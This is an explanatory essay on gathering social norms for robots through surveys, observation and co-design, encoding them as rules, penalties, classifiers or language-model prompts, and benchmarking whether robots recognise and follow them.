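A survey can reach people whom no committee would invite. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, developed a detailed way of running one. They describe a norm as a combination of five things:

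N = ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

S is the community, C the context and A the action. D_f is how strongly people demand the action of one another, on a scale that can run from −1 (strictly prohibited) through 0 (merely permitted) to +1 (strictly required). P is how widely people comply. Queueing for coffee is a norm, but putting milk in it isn't, because many people do that without demanding it of anyone else.

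To find out which norms a place brings to mind, Malle and colleagues showed 80 online participants pictures of four places each, from a set of eight that included a library, a beach and a boardroom. Participants had up to a minute per picture to type either what one is "supposed to do here" or what one is "not allowed to do here". They listed between 3.7 and 7.4 norms per place on average, and typically about 1.5 fewer prohibitions than requirements. Two assistants then grouped answers that meant the same thing, such as "read" and "read a book".

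The lists differed a lot between places. Malle and colleagues took the ten most common requirements for each of the eight places and found that 70 of the 80 appeared for only one place, as did 37 of the 80 prohibitions. A catalogue that works in a library will therefore be little help in a restaurant, and a company whose robot moves between many kinds of room will have to run many surveys.

In another study, 100 people looked at a picture of a place and judged whether each of 14 actions applied there. Seven actions came from that place's own list and seven from the lists for other places. Nearly everyone recognised the place's own requirements, but they also accepted about half of those from other places. Some of these may have applied, since libraries aren't the only places where people should keep quiet. Even so, designers who ask people to answer yes or no to a plausible norm should expect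 a fair number to say yes. Letting people type their own answers first gives a better idea of which norms they think of themselves.

Participants were also slower to recognise prohibitions and less consistent about them. Designers who rely on a survey may therefore program a receptionist robot to greet visitors and offer them a seat, but leave out the rule against announcing across the lobby which doctor a visitor has come to see.

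Malle and colleagues call the results a Starting Norm Base, to which the makers of a nursing robot, for example, would add norms from training materials, hospital manuals and interviews. People from the community then teach the system by playing a Norm Learning Game. For example, a teacher tells the system that it is at the front desk and has to take Ms Jones her medication. The system proposes a series of steps, and the teacher corrects them. It may have mistaken where it is, left out a norm, or given one the wrong weight, for instance by walking in because the door is open when it should announce itself first. The game starts as text and later moves to virtual reality, so mistakes hurt nobody. The system can also compare what different teachers said and point out contradictions. The researchers had not fully tested the method when they published it, but the game has an advantage over a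 questionnaire because people often notice a missing norm only when they see something go wrong.

### What a majority can hide

Once people have answered, somebody has to decide how much support a norm needs. If 51 of 100 people want a norm and 49 don't, a simple majority vote produces a robot that almost half of them think behaves badly. Political philosophers call this the tyranny of the majority. The designers could require a larger majority, but Coggins and Steinert point out that this favours norms that nobody has questioned for years. Their example is the handshake, which most English speakers regard as the proper greeting even though it spreads germs and forces people who dislike touching strangers to do so.

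A large overall majority can also hide a split between groups. Suppose an office has 100 staff, 90 from a cultural majority and 10 from a minority. The designers ask them whether the robot should offer every visitor its hand, and 70 people in the majority and one in the minority say yes. The total of 71 would satisfy even a rule requiring two-thirds support, but 78 per cent of the majority support the norm, compared with 10 per cent of the minority.

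The designers can find this out only if they survey enough people and report the results by group. If they picked 20 of the staff at random, they would have about a one in ten chance of including nobody from the minority. Large surveys need a similar breakdown. The Moral Machine, which collected judgements online about how driverless cars should behave in crashes, reported its results by country as well as overall.

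Once the office has found the split, it seems sensible to ask the nine who said no why they object to the handshake. If they just find it old-fashioned, the office can reasonably follow the majority. If it conflicts with their religion, the robot should wait for the visitor to offer a hand first, which would barely inconvenience the other 90. Adopting only the norms that most people in each group support seems less sensible, because six people could then block a rule about which side of the corridor the robot uses.

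### What people say and what they think

Counting answers also assumes that people answer honestly. The psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that many American students disliked heavy drinking on campus but believed that their friends approved of it. They drank anyway, because they didn't want to be left out. In the 1970s the sociologist Hubert O'Gorman found that white Americans overestimated how many other white people supported strict racial segregation, which was a minority view. Both are cases of pluralistic ignorance, in which people misjudge what others in their group think. If designers had asked those students in front of one another what a campus robot should do at a party, they might well have built one that handed out more drinks than many of the students privately wanted.

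Three questions are enough to expose the problem. In another invented example, a hospital wants to know whether its robot should address doctors by title, as the staff do. It asks 100 people:

- At a meeting, with a show of hands: should people here address doctors by title? Eighty say yes.
- On an anonymous form: do you personally think people here should address doctors by title? Forty say yes.
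- On the same form: how many of the 100 people here do you think will say yes to the previous question? The average guess is 78.

If the hospital had only held the meeting, it would have put the norm in the catalogue with 80 per cent support. The anonymous answers show that at least 40 people raised their hands for a norm they don't believe in. They probably did so because they thought they were alone in disliking it, since people's guesses overestimated private support by an average of 38 percentage points. If the average guess had been 42, people would have known how unpopular the norm was, and the hospital should have looked for another explanation, such as a senior doctor watching the vote.

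Malle and colleagues asked what one is "supposed to do", which is a good way to learn what people expect of one another but not whether they like it. The hospital's staff could all type "use titles" within the first ten seconds even if most of them wished the custom gone. A robot that then used titles all day would give them further misleading evidence that everyone else approves. The hospital would do better to publish the three figures before it programs anything, since the staff may drop the titles once they see the results.

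### Watching what people do

The designers could also record people at work instead of asking them questions. Observation captures things that people do well but describe badly, such as how long to hold someone's gaze or when to nod. Unlike a standard, it also reflects the place where the robot will work. However, it misses many prohibitions and requires a lot of recording, which many people dislike, especially in a hospital.

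Pluralistic ignorance is an even bigger problem here than in a survey, which can at least include an anonymous form. The 40 people in the hospital who privately want titles behave the same way as the people who merely go along with them, so no amount of video will distinguish the two groups.

Recorded behaviour also contains paths of least resistance. A robot that learned from meetings at Coggins and Steinert's imagined company, for example, could learn to listen less carefully to female managers. *Potential Ways to Detect Unfairness in HRI* (2023) describes a similar real case, in which researchers used data from people to train a robot's listening behaviour, meaning the small signals that show someone is paying attention. The resulting models treated participants differently depending on their gender identity, though nobody had written a rule telling them to.

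Users may not question such behaviour when they see it. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) notes that people tend to think machine-learning models are more objective than humans, and the biases in a model aren't always obvious. The paper recommends regularly auditing what robots learn, not just before release.

Asking people for recommendations doesn't avoid the influence of habit either, since the same company's staff might still choose a masculine voice for a robot that gives orders. *Giving Robots a Voice* (2024) offers some evidence that people think of robots this way. Participants tended to describe male-looking robots as "assertive" and "functional", and female-looking ones as "playful" and "friendly". The researchers then gave them a fact sheet on implicit bias and a test of their own bias. Participants answered most questions about the fact sheet correctly, but showed no significant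 decrease in bias. A short training session before a survey is therefore unlikely to solve the problem. Having people create the voices themselves worked better, producing a more balanced range of voices even though the pictures of robots were unbalanced.

Some researchers would rather not compile a catalogue of norms from past behaviour. *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) describes a shift towards robots that adjust on the spot to people's faces, gaze and gestures. Supporters of this approach argue that norms emerge from behaviour, so it makes little sense to fix them in advance. The idea is attractive for distance and timing, because a robot can step back when a visitor does, whatever the average visitor prefers. But it depends on people showing that they mind. A junior employee who has learned to smile at rude managers will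 probably smile at a rude robot too, so the robot will not adjust.

### Designing the robot with the people it affects

In co-design, people who will live or work with a robot help to shape it rather than only answering questions about it. Dogan, Geijer-Simpson and colleagues (2026) use co-design in *Designing Social Robots for Inclusive Child Wellbeing Assessment*, a recent project on robots that would help assess the wellbeing of children aged 8 to 11 who have trouble with ordinary questionnaires. Some of these children have developmental language disorder, which makes it hard to understand or use spoken language. Others have fled their home countries and are still learning a new language.

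The researchers sketched activities for a child and a robot, then discussed them with 14 adults in four online focus groups. The participants raised points that a general survey would almost certainly have missed. One warned that the robot looked a bit like a soldier, which could frighten a child who had lived through a war. A mother said that her son, who learned to speak late, relies on body language and often thinks she is angry when she isn't. A robot with a blank face might upset him in the same way. Several participants noticed that the robot led every activity and the child only responded, and one asked what would happen if the child wanted to start an activity.

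After hearing from parents, the team changed its plans between sessions, replacing a storytelling task with describing a picture and reducing a set of acting games to copying gestures. Each participant gave about 90 minutes to two hours and received a voucher for £15 or 200 Swedish kronor. The direct costs were small, but the labour was considerable. Two researchers ran each session, two coded every transcript independently, and a bilingual colleague translated the Swedish discussions by hand.

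This kind of work is a good remedy for norm bias. A woman who wears a niqab would have spotted the problem with the receptionist robot within about a minute. It also helps address disagreement that a majority vote conceals, because one person can explain an objection that would otherwise be a single "no" against 71 votes in favour.

Co-design can't help people who don't take part. These focus groups included no children or refugee parents. The researchers judged the subject too sensitive for the parents, so they recruited professionals who work with refugee children. That was considerate, but it meant that seven professionals spoke for families whose customs they may know only from work. Of the 14 participants, 13 were women, and many of the participants came from the researchers' own professional networks. An office would have similar trouble including its visitors, who have little reason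 to join a long discussion about a reception desk they will pass only once.

Group discussion is also a poor way to detect pluralistic ignorance. Coggins and Steinert suggest using focus groups to ask whether people truly endorse a norm, but people who hide their views from colleagues will hide them there too, particularly if their manager has joined. Designers should collect anonymous answers first and then show the group the results. Habits are even harder to detect, because people can't report a habit they haven't noticed. Someone would have to show the company's staff a recording of how they listen to their female managers.

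Finally, participants may have no say in the most important decision, which is whether to use a robot at all. One person in the parents' group thought that talking about feelings needed empathy, pace and breaks, and concluded of the robot, "I don't think that this is for that". By then Dogan and colleagues had already chosen to study assessment by robot and were asking how to do it well. They did report the objection, and their participants insisted that a robot should not replace people. But a company that has already bought its robots could run equally careful sessions and change only minor details, such as the colour of the lights.

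The office with the reception desk can guard against this by agreeing beforehand which decisions the participants can overturn, including whether to have the robot. It should also record, beside each norm in the catalogue, who proposed it, who objected and why. When customs change, whoever updates the catalogue will want to know whether the rule about handshakes came from the staff, a standard or an engineer's personal preference.

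## Turning norms into robot behaviour

Once the office has agreed on a catalogue, its robot still can't act on an entry such as "let people out of the lift first". Someone has to connect those words to the robot's cameras, microphones and motors. Engineers have done this by writing rules, by training robots with rewards and penalties, and more recently by giving written norms to a large language model. Whichever method they choose, the robot has to get through roughly the same steps:

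1. Sense the context. Software turns images and sounds into statements such as "a person is one metre away" or "this is a waiting room".
2. Activate the relevant norms, since most of the catalogue doesn't apply at any given moment.
3. Rank those norms, in case two of them call for different things.
4. Choose an action that serves the robot's goal and respects the norms with the highest rank.
5. Check the action before carrying it out, because the situation may have changed or the planner may have made a mistake.

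A robot can fail at one step while doing the others perfectly. If it mistakes a queue in its camera feed for a group of friends chatting, it will push in, even if its catalogue of norms includes a rule against doing so.

### A norm as a record

Programmers often store each norm as a record with fixed fields. A norm about giving up a seat might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Context | The robot is sitting in a public place and an elderly person is standing nearby |
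| Who it binds | The robot |
| Act | Obligatory: stand up and offer the seat |
| Priority | Below safety rules, above finishing the task quickly |
| Exceptions | Another seat is free, or the person has already declined |

The five-part definition from Malle and colleagues also includes the community and how strongly its members demand the act, but it has no separate part for exceptions. The field that specifies who must follow the norm is easy to forget, but it would have screened out the receptionist robot's rule about uncovering one's face.

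### The robot at the post office

Ribino and Lodato, researchers at the Italian institute ICAR-CNR, describe an older system that works this way. Their robot has to collect a packet from a post office and has three norms: greet people politely (N1), say "I'm sorry" after bumping into someone (N2), and give up its seat to the elderly (N3).

The robot starts with a plan for collecting the packet. When it bumps into someone, the collision activates N2. No other norm competes with N2, so the robot adds an apology to its plan before carrying on. Later it sees a free chair and sits down. When a senior arrives, N3 becomes active and sitting becomes undesirable, so the robot changes its plan again and gives up the chair. Norms can therefore remove actions from a plan as well as add them. Ribino and Lodato don't describe a separate checking step, but one would be useful, for example to stop the robot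 apologising to a person who has already walked away.

The software has three layers. The top layer represents goals, norms and expectations, the middle layer decides which tasks to perform, and the bottom layer performs them. A programmer can therefore change a norm without changing the code that moves the robot's legs. The robot may ignore a norm if nobody seems to expect it to comply, which resembles Bicchieri's conditional preference. Ribino and Lodato don't explain how the robot would detect such expectations.

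The paper presents the post office as a scenario and reports no experiment. The scenario also shows the danger of copying norms from people. Robots don't get tired, so a better norm here would be never to take a chair that someone else might want.

### SONAR

Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad (2024) built a more complete system in *SONAR* and ran it on a Nao, a small humanoid robot. The system uses the belief-desire-intention model from artificial intelligence, which divides an agent's state into what it currently treats as true (beliefs), the goals it could pursue (desires), and the plans it has begun to carry out (intentions).

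Every 0.2 seconds, one program collects the latest data from the programs that handle vision, speech and posture. The main program turns the data into beliefs, works out which norms apply, sets goals and selects plans. For example, one norm obliges the robot to greet a person if the person is visible at a social distance, the situation is social and the robot hasn't greeted them yet. Another norm forbids the robot from introducing a topic before the greeting.

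When several goals compete, the robot follows a fixed order. It puts greeting first, then commands such as shutting down, then answering what the person has just said. That order suits a friendly chat, but most engineers would presumably want a shutdown command to come before a greeting.

Many norms contain vague words, such as "don't stand too close". With a sharp limit of 1.2 metres, the robot would treat 1.19 metres as rude and 1.21 as fine. SONAR uses fuzzy logic instead, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. Suppose "close" is completely true up to 0.5 metres and falls evenly to 0 at 1.5 metres. For a distance d between those limits, the degree of truth is

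close(d) = 1.5 − d

At 0.8 metres, "close" is true to degree 0.7, and "medium distance" might be true to degree 0.3. If the rules set the robot's volume at 40 decibels when someone is close and 60 at a medium distance, a simple weighted average gives 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 60 = 46 decibels. SONAR's calculation is more complex, but it also blends the rules, so the robot's voice changes gradually as someone approaches.

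Blending rules can hide a conflict between them. SONAR's rules make the robot speak quietly in personal situations, and loudly to anyone it takes for a captain, as a sign of respect. Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad designed the rules to avoid conflicts, but these two conflict whenever a captain shares a secret, as one participant in their study did.

### What happened when people met SONAR

The study took place in December 2022, with 25 adults from Delft University of Technology. Each person talked to the Nao twice, for up to ten minutes each time. The robot used SONAR's norms in one conversation, and in the other the researchers disabled them, so it only replied using the same language model, DialoGPT-medium. The order was random, and participants knew the two versions only as robots A and B. They had five tasks in each conversation, and the researchers counted how often the robot with norms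 responded as intended.

| What the participant did | What the robot should have done | Successes out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Greeted the robot | Ask the person's name and about their day | 24 |
| Put on a captain's hat | Salute and speak formally | 25 |
| Told it a secret | Reassure the person and use their name | 18 |
| Took an interest in an object | Look at the object and talk about it | 13 |
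| Said goodbye | Confirm that the person was leaving, then say goodbye | 16 |

Five people never told a secret, so the robot handled secrets better than the result suggests. Its result for the hat is worse than it looks, because the robot became deferential whenever it saw a captain's hat, even one lying on the table, and did so at the wrong moment 11 times. It also started talking about objects at the wrong moment 26 times. Most of these failures occurred while the robot was sensing the context or activating norms, and a better catalogue alone wouldn't have prevented them.

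Reasoning about norms raised the average reply time from 1.53 to 1.87 seconds. But the delays varied much more, and some participants left the room before the robot said goodbye.

Participants rated the version with norms significantly higher on 21 of 65 questions, when chance alone would produce about three. They found it more sociable and considerate, and enjoyed talking to it more. The largest difference was in how appropriate they found its behaviour. The abstract also reports higher perceived trust, but the results section reports no significant difference. Participants were, however, more willing to follow this version's advice.

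The study doesn't show that norms caused these differences. SONAR also made the robot ask questions, gesture and look where the person was looking, so a lively robot with poor manners might also have scored well. The statistical tests could detect only SONAR's advantages, not its disadvantages. Some participants preferred parts of the plain version, and four described it as more interesting or more verbal. The participants were also an unusual group, since 68 per cent were PhD students or researchers.

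### Adapting to another society

The researchers turned off SONAR's ability to adapt during that study, because adapting requires more data than two short conversations provide. They tested adaptation in simulation instead, with two invented societies that had the same norms but understood the words in them differently. For example, a "medium" distance averaged 0.92 metres in society A and 1 metre in society B. People in B also gestured less.

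SONAR started with the rules, such as keeping a medium distance in sociable situations, but had to learn what "medium" meant. It collected measurements for each of eight kinds of situation. Once it had enough measurements for one kind, it moved the centre of "medium" towards their average and adjusted the width of the range to match their spread.

SONAR made its first adjustment after 73 simulated interactions when it required 10 measurements, and after 313 when it required 40. Its estimates of the centres soon came close to the true values, even when it misread one situation in five.

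This ability is useful, but it only lets SONAR tune norms already in its catalogue, not discover missing ones. SONAR would also pick up people's bad habits, like any robot that learns by watching.

### Rules with exceptions

Researchers working on written rules now focus more on exceptions. Several research groups use SLEEC rules, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms they express. A rule has the form "when this happens, do that, unless...".

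*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) shows how such rules can conflict in a prototype home-care robot. One rule requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another requires a call within four minutes if someone is lying on the floor, but if the person doesn't agree, the robot must not call for several minutes. If a man falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm then goes off, the first rule requires the robot to call while the second still forbids it.

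Software for analysing the rules detected this conflict before anyone got hurt. The researchers suggest shortening the ban to one minute, which leaves time to call about the smoke. The analysis also found that the robot would never call for help for an unconscious person, because that person can't agree to it. The researchers therefore suggest applying the ban only if the person is responsive. To check this, the robot needs a new ability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and recognising whether anyone answers.

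De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) address the checking step in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*. They built a separate program that monitors the situation, determines which rules apply and makes the robot take the required action. They tested it in 750 simulated situations on a small robot and report that it enforced the rules effectively with negligible delay. People can also change the rules while the robot is running.

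Even the word "unless" can cause trouble. One of their rules is for a robot that helps patients exercise. If a patient stops, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise, unless the patient did too few repetitions, in which case it offers encouragement. If it has already offered encouragement, it asks on a screen how the patient is. If the exercise has caused a physical problem, the robot suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

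In this system, each exception counts only if the earlier ones hold. A patient who finishes every repetition and then feels pain will therefore see the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues chose the order to avoid needless interruptions, and they expect the robot's main program to handle severe problems. In the language that Calinescu and colleagues use, the last exception that holds seems to take precedence, so the same patient would get a nurse. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) recommends replacing "unless" with an explicit if–then–else structure to avoid this ambiguity.

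### When norms conflict

*A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) classifies conflicts by how the two acts are related. For a library robot, the conflict is direct if one norm requires it to greet visitors and another forbids this. If one norm requires a spoken greeting and another forbids speaking, the conflict is indirect, because a spoken greeting is one way of speaking. If one norm requires the robot to help visitors and another forbids speaking, the two acts overlap, and the robot can satisfy both norms by pointing at the right shelf.

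Sometimes no action satisfies both norms. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) then looks for a set of compatible norms that keeps the most important and relevant ones. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017) lets a robot temporarily suspend a norm, with a penalty proportional to the norm's weight. If the penalty is 100 for ignoring a smoke alarm and 20 for overriding the fallen man's refusal, the robot will call for help.

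### Penalties and hard constraints

Penalties of this kind are also the simplest way to teach norms through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to prefer those that earn more reward. The designers reduce the reward whenever the program breaks a norm.

Suppose cutting into a queue saves a robot time worth 10 points, and waiting scores 0. If the penalty for cutting in is 5, the robot gains 10 − 5 = 5 points, so it cuts in. If the penalty is 12, it would lose 2 points, so it waits. But if the training software detects only 80 per cent of violations, the expected penalty is 0.8 × 12 = 9.6 points, which is less than the 10 points gained, so the robot cuts in.

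A robot penalised for breaking a norm will therefore still break it when doing so earns more points than the penalty takes away. This is sometimes sensible, since a robot carrying a defibrillator should push past a queue. But the robot will also push past for a customer who has paid extra for fast delivery, if that earns enough points, because the number of points doesn't indicate why a delivery is valuable. Malle and colleagues raise the related problem that an ordinary reward function doesn't distinguish a community's norms from one person's preferences.

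It is also hard to choose the right penalty. *CSPO* (2026) notes that penalties often have to be large, or different for each problem, and can make behaviour too cautious. With a penalty of 1,000, the robot might avoid any post office where it can't tell who is queuing.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, criticise the use of fixed penalties in deep learning generally to enforce requirements that are supposed to be non-negotiable. They point out that lowering a penalty relaxes the requirement but can pass for routine tuning. Sometimes no penalty value gives the intended result. Suppose the post office allows queue-cutting on at most 5 per cent of trips, and every trip is like the one above. The robot always cuts in if the penalty is below 10 and never does if it is above 10. At exactly 10, both options score the same.

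They illustrate the alternative with a penalty that changes during training. In the queue example, the designers could update it after each round of trips:

new penalty = old penalty + 4 × (share of trips with a violation − 0.05)

Starting from 0, the penalty rises by 3.8 each round the robot cuts in, and reaches 11.4 after three. The robot then waits, and the penalty falls by 0.2 per round until the benefit of cutting in outweighs it again. In the long run the robot cuts in during one round out of 20, which is the 5 per cent limit. Ramirez and colleagues warn that a program can meet a limit in training and still exceed it in new situations. People in the queue may also object to any rule that lets the robot cut in a set share of the time.

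*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) treats compliance as a separate objective from the task and reports that its punishments work whatever their size. If designers rank compliance first, a penalty of 5 deters the robot as well as a penalty of 12, because no gain on the task can make up for either penalty.

A hard constraint removes the forbidden act from the robot's options, so no reward can lead the robot to choose it. Anyone can read the constraint and test whether the robot obeys it. But hard constraints can rule out everything a robot could do, as with the fallen man and the smoke alarm. It seems best to keep them for a few acts that almost nothing could excuse, check in advance that they don't conflict, and enforce minor courtesies with penalties.

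### Learning from Goofus and Gallant

Designers can't set a penalty for every rude act in advance, so some researchers have trained software to recognise rudeness. *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019) used *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights*, to train a classifier that judges whether a description of behaviour is acceptable. Goofus behaves badly and Gallant behaves well, so every panel is already labelled as good or bad behaviour. Researchers call such a model a normative prior, because it gives a robot some information about good behaviour before it starts learning a task.

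*Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) tested the classifier in three simulated worlds described in text. One was a small post office, where the program played a clerk who earned points for stamping forms. The clerk could also help customers, but each time it did, it lost the chance to earn points for one form.

The researchers first multiplied the reward for each action by a score from the classifier. The clerk still almost never helped anyone, because stamping earned more reward. They then left the reward alone and used the classifier to re-rank the available actions at each step. That clerk helped much more often, but earned only about 40 per cent of the highest score they observed. Multiplying the reward worked better in a world where a superhero had to stop a bank robbery. The program chose peaceful methods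 almost every time with that approach, and less consistently with re-ranking.

On average, the classifier oddly leaned towards judging annoying one's teammates acceptable and walking south unacceptable. Wording also affected behaviour: with one of three sets of descriptions of the same actions, the superhero mixed peaceful and violent methods. Al Nahian and colleagues say that models trained and assessed in such worlds shouldn't be used in real settings.

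The stories also come from one culture. Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025), in *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment*, released 1,387 texts from strips published between 1995 and 2017. Each text is classed as either good or bad behaviour. When the researchers asked people which social principle each panel illustrated, they agreed only moderately, so the researchers used a language model to get more consistent labels. Consistent labels are easier to learn from, but they may hide real disagreement about what a story teaches.

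### Giving norms to a language model

SONAR's language model only handled conversation, but in recent prototypes a language model often acts as the planner. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro in this role. Each model was given a picture of a simulated scene, an everyday goal and a list of possible actions, and was asked for a sequence of actions.

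Designers can add norms to a planner's prompt in several ways. For the post office, they could give a broad hint, such as "follow public rules", or state the rule, such as "join the end of the queue". Neither requires retraining. But a stated rule helps only if someone foresaw that it would be relevant, and a robot that moves around a town may need thousands of rules.

Retrieval is meant to solve that problem. Software searches a large collection for norms that seem to fit the situation and adds them to the prompt. Zhao and colleagues retrieved the top five from NormBank, which has about 150,000 entries. For one planner, this helped less than a description of the relevant parts of the scene. They also trained a model to generate a short note from the picture, describing what mattered in it and which norm might apply.

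### Comparing the approaches

| Approach | Inspectability | Coverage | Exceptions | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | People can read every rule | Only situations that someone foresaw | Precise, if someone wrote them down | Edit the rule and check for new conflicts |
| Penalties in training | People can read the penalty but not what the robot learned from it | Mostly situations similar to those in training | The robot breaks the norm whenever it gains enough | Change the penalty and retrain |
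| Classifier trained on stories | People can read the stories but can't easily explain a score | Broad, but tied to one culture and sensitive to wording | Poor, because behaviour is either good or bad | Change the stories or labels and retrain |
| Language model with norms in its prompt | People can read the prompt but can't be sure how the model uses it | Very broad | Flexible but unreliable | Edit the prompt and test again |

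Written rules are the easiest to inspect and correct, but Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad acknowledge that nobody can write them by hand for every situation. Language models can cover more situations but are harder to inspect and correct, so combining the two seems more promising than using either alone.

Calinescu and colleagues propose something similar. They would use the rules first to label examples of good and bad behaviour for training, and then as guardrails while the robot is running. In the post office, a language model could decide how to apologise to the person the robot bumped into, while a written rule stopped the robot from cutting the queue. The guardrail would still depend on the robot's sensors, and a robot that defers to a hat on a table may also fail to recognise a queue.

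## Testing whether the robot recognises and follows norms

Suppose the post office robot now uses a language model as its planner. Its makers could show it a picture of someone pushing into a queue and ask whether that was rude, and it would probably answer correctly. They could also send it to fetch a parcel and watch where it stands, a test on which it might do worse. Or they could put it in a post office where customers take numbered tickets, without telling it about the tickets, and measure how long it keeps looking for a queue.

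The picture tests whether the robot knows a familiar norm, the errand tests whether it applies the norm without a reminder, and the tickets test whether it can learn an unfamiliar one. Only the ticket test requires normative competence. Researchers have built tests of each ability, and models that do well on one test often do badly on another.

### Knowing a familiar norm

Models do best when someone asks them directly about a well-known norm. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) tested five models on 30 short stories about knocking on doors, not littering, queuing, being punctual and offering a seat to an elderly person. In some stories, a character breaks the norm and bystanders say nothing, offer gentle advice or scold. In the most complicated ones, somebody also scolds the bystanders who said nothing. The models answered eight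 questions about each story, such as what the norm was and whether anyone broke it. GPT-4o's answers matched the human answers 98.75 per cent of the time when it read the stories, and 92.5 per cent when it saw them as comic strips.

Each of those stories centres on a norm, which makes the norm hard to miss. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,853 harder multiple-choice questions about first-person videos of everyday life. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in mud, and the norm of helping conflicts with the need to stay on safe ground. The model has to pick the best of five actions and the best justification for it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model tested, got both right 53.7 per cent of the time, compared with 92.4 per cent for people. The researchers examined the models' reasoning on 100 questions and attributed most of the errors to poor reasoning about norms rather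 than misreading the video.

Models also know the norms of some countries much better than those of others. *NormViz* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,272 pairs of images covering 16 countries. The images in each pair differ only in a detail that matters locally. For example, a guest in Japan gives a plate decorated with either three koi or four, and four is offensive because the word sounds like the word for death. A model must label each image as culturally significant, offensive or neutral, and a pair counts as correct only if both labels are right. Random guessing would get 11 per cent of pairs right. The best model got 25.3 per cent, and models did worst on countries such as India, Indonesia and Kenya. Replacing the images with written descriptions raised the best score to only 45.3 per cent, so misreading the images was not the main problem.

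A model that can apply a norm may still fail to do so unprompted. In *Where Norms and References Collide*, Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models written scenes in which someone asks for an object without saying which one. For instance, a cook who asks for "the spatula" presumably wants the clean one. The models chose the expected object 44 per cent of the time on average, and 70.5 per cent when the researchers listed the relevant norms. GPT-4.1 went from 59.6 to 99.6 per cent, so almost all its mistakes came from failing to retrieve a norm that it could apply.

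### Scoring the goal and the norm separately

The makers of a parcel-collecting robot need to score both norm compliance and parcels collected, along with the share of runs in which the robot reached the goal and kept the norm. If they score only compliance, a robot that never leaves its charging dock gets full marks because it never pushes into a queue. A robot that shoves its way to the counter does best when only parcels count.

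Zhao and colleagues built NormAct this way. It has 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of 11 kinds of task, such as crossing a road, collecting a package or finding a drink in a friend's house. The instructions give an ordinary goal without stating the norm, but the picture contains enough information to infer it. For example, the planner has to reach a bin across the road, and the picture shows a crosswalk. The researchers checked that the goal in every scene can be reached without breaking the norm.

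The test scored the planner's actions, not its stated intentions, so a plan to "be polite" earned no credit. It also counted violations along the way, even if everything looked fine at the end.

GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each attempted all the scenes, making 1,650 runs. Without any hint about norms, they reached 67.4 per cent of goals, kept 24.7 per cent of norms and did both in 20.3 per cent of runs. The remaining outcomes follow by subtraction:

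| | Kept the norm | Broke the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 20.3% | 47.1% |
| Missed the goal | 4.4% | 28.2% |

The most common result was therefore that the robot did its job but broke the norm. A company that tested only whether the robot did its job would have counted those runs as successes.

### What happens when planners get a hint

The researchers then repeated every scene with a broad hint, such as "Please follow traffic rules", and again with the rule itself, such as a reminder to use the crosswalk. The broad hint raised norm compliance from 24.7 to 43.9 per cent, and the stated rule raised it to 63.8 per cent. Since nothing else changed, the planners were able to comply in many scenes where they hadn't done so unprompted.

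Results varied widely between tasks, which the averages do not show. Planners stayed out of a private bedroom in 0.7 per cent of runs without a hint and in 71.3 per cent with the rule. They never washed a used dish without a hint, but did so in 42.7 per cent of runs with the rule.

The results for queueing are more worrying. Planners kept that norm in 9.3 per cent of runs without a hint and in only 32.0 per cent when told not to cut in line. GPT-4o, an older model, had answered questions about queueing and similar norms almost perfectly. The two tests are too different for an exact comparison, but a high score on questions about queues is evidently a poor predictor of whether a robot will stand in the right place. The planners may also have had trouble finding the end of the line, which a stated rule wouldn't fix.

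Hints can make a robot more polite but less useful. In one task, a lost robot must ask someone for directions without interrupting a conversation. A hint stating the rule raised norm compliance from 68.7 to 92.7 per cent, but the share of runs that also reached the goal fell from 56.0 to 42.7 per cent. Presumably, many of the planners avoided interrupting by not asking anyone.

Zhao and colleagues used a language model to label the cause of each failure across all the tasks. Failures to work out the norm fell from 47.3 per cent of runs without a hint to 12.5 per cent of runs with the rule, while failures to balance the norm with the goal rose from 6.8 to 21.9 per cent. The labels are only a rough guide, because a human reviewer who could see them agreed with 97 of 120.

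### Why planners miss norms they know

To find the cause, the researchers kept Gemini 3 Pro as the planner and changed only the extra information it received.

| Extra information | Kept the norm | Kept the norm and reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five general norms retrieved from NormBank | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| Broad hint | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| Note generated from the picture by a second model | 50.2% | 46.0% |
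| Description of the relevant facts, written by a person | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| The rule itself | 70.4% | 59.6% |

The description for the queueing task mentions that several people are already standing in an ordered line near the pickup point, but doesn't say that one ought to join the end. Descriptions like this raised compliance almost as much as stating the rule did, so the planner must already have had some grasp of the norms. Its failures came mostly from missing the facts in the picture that made a norm relevant. If that is right, designers will gain more by helping a robot notice facts like the line than by giving it a longer list of norms.

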